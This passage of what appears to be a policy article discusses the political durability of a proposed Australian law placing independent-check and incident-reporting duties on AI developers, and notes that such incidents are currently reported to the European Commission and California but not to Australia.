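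A change of government is less of a threat to this law than to the duty of care, because an opposition senator, the Liberal Jonno Duniam, co-chairs the committee that asked for independent checks on AI companies. American objections are harder to predict, since the new duties would fall almost entirely on American companies but have little to do with speech.

Until the duties begin, developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission and to California, and have no equivalent duty to tell Australia.
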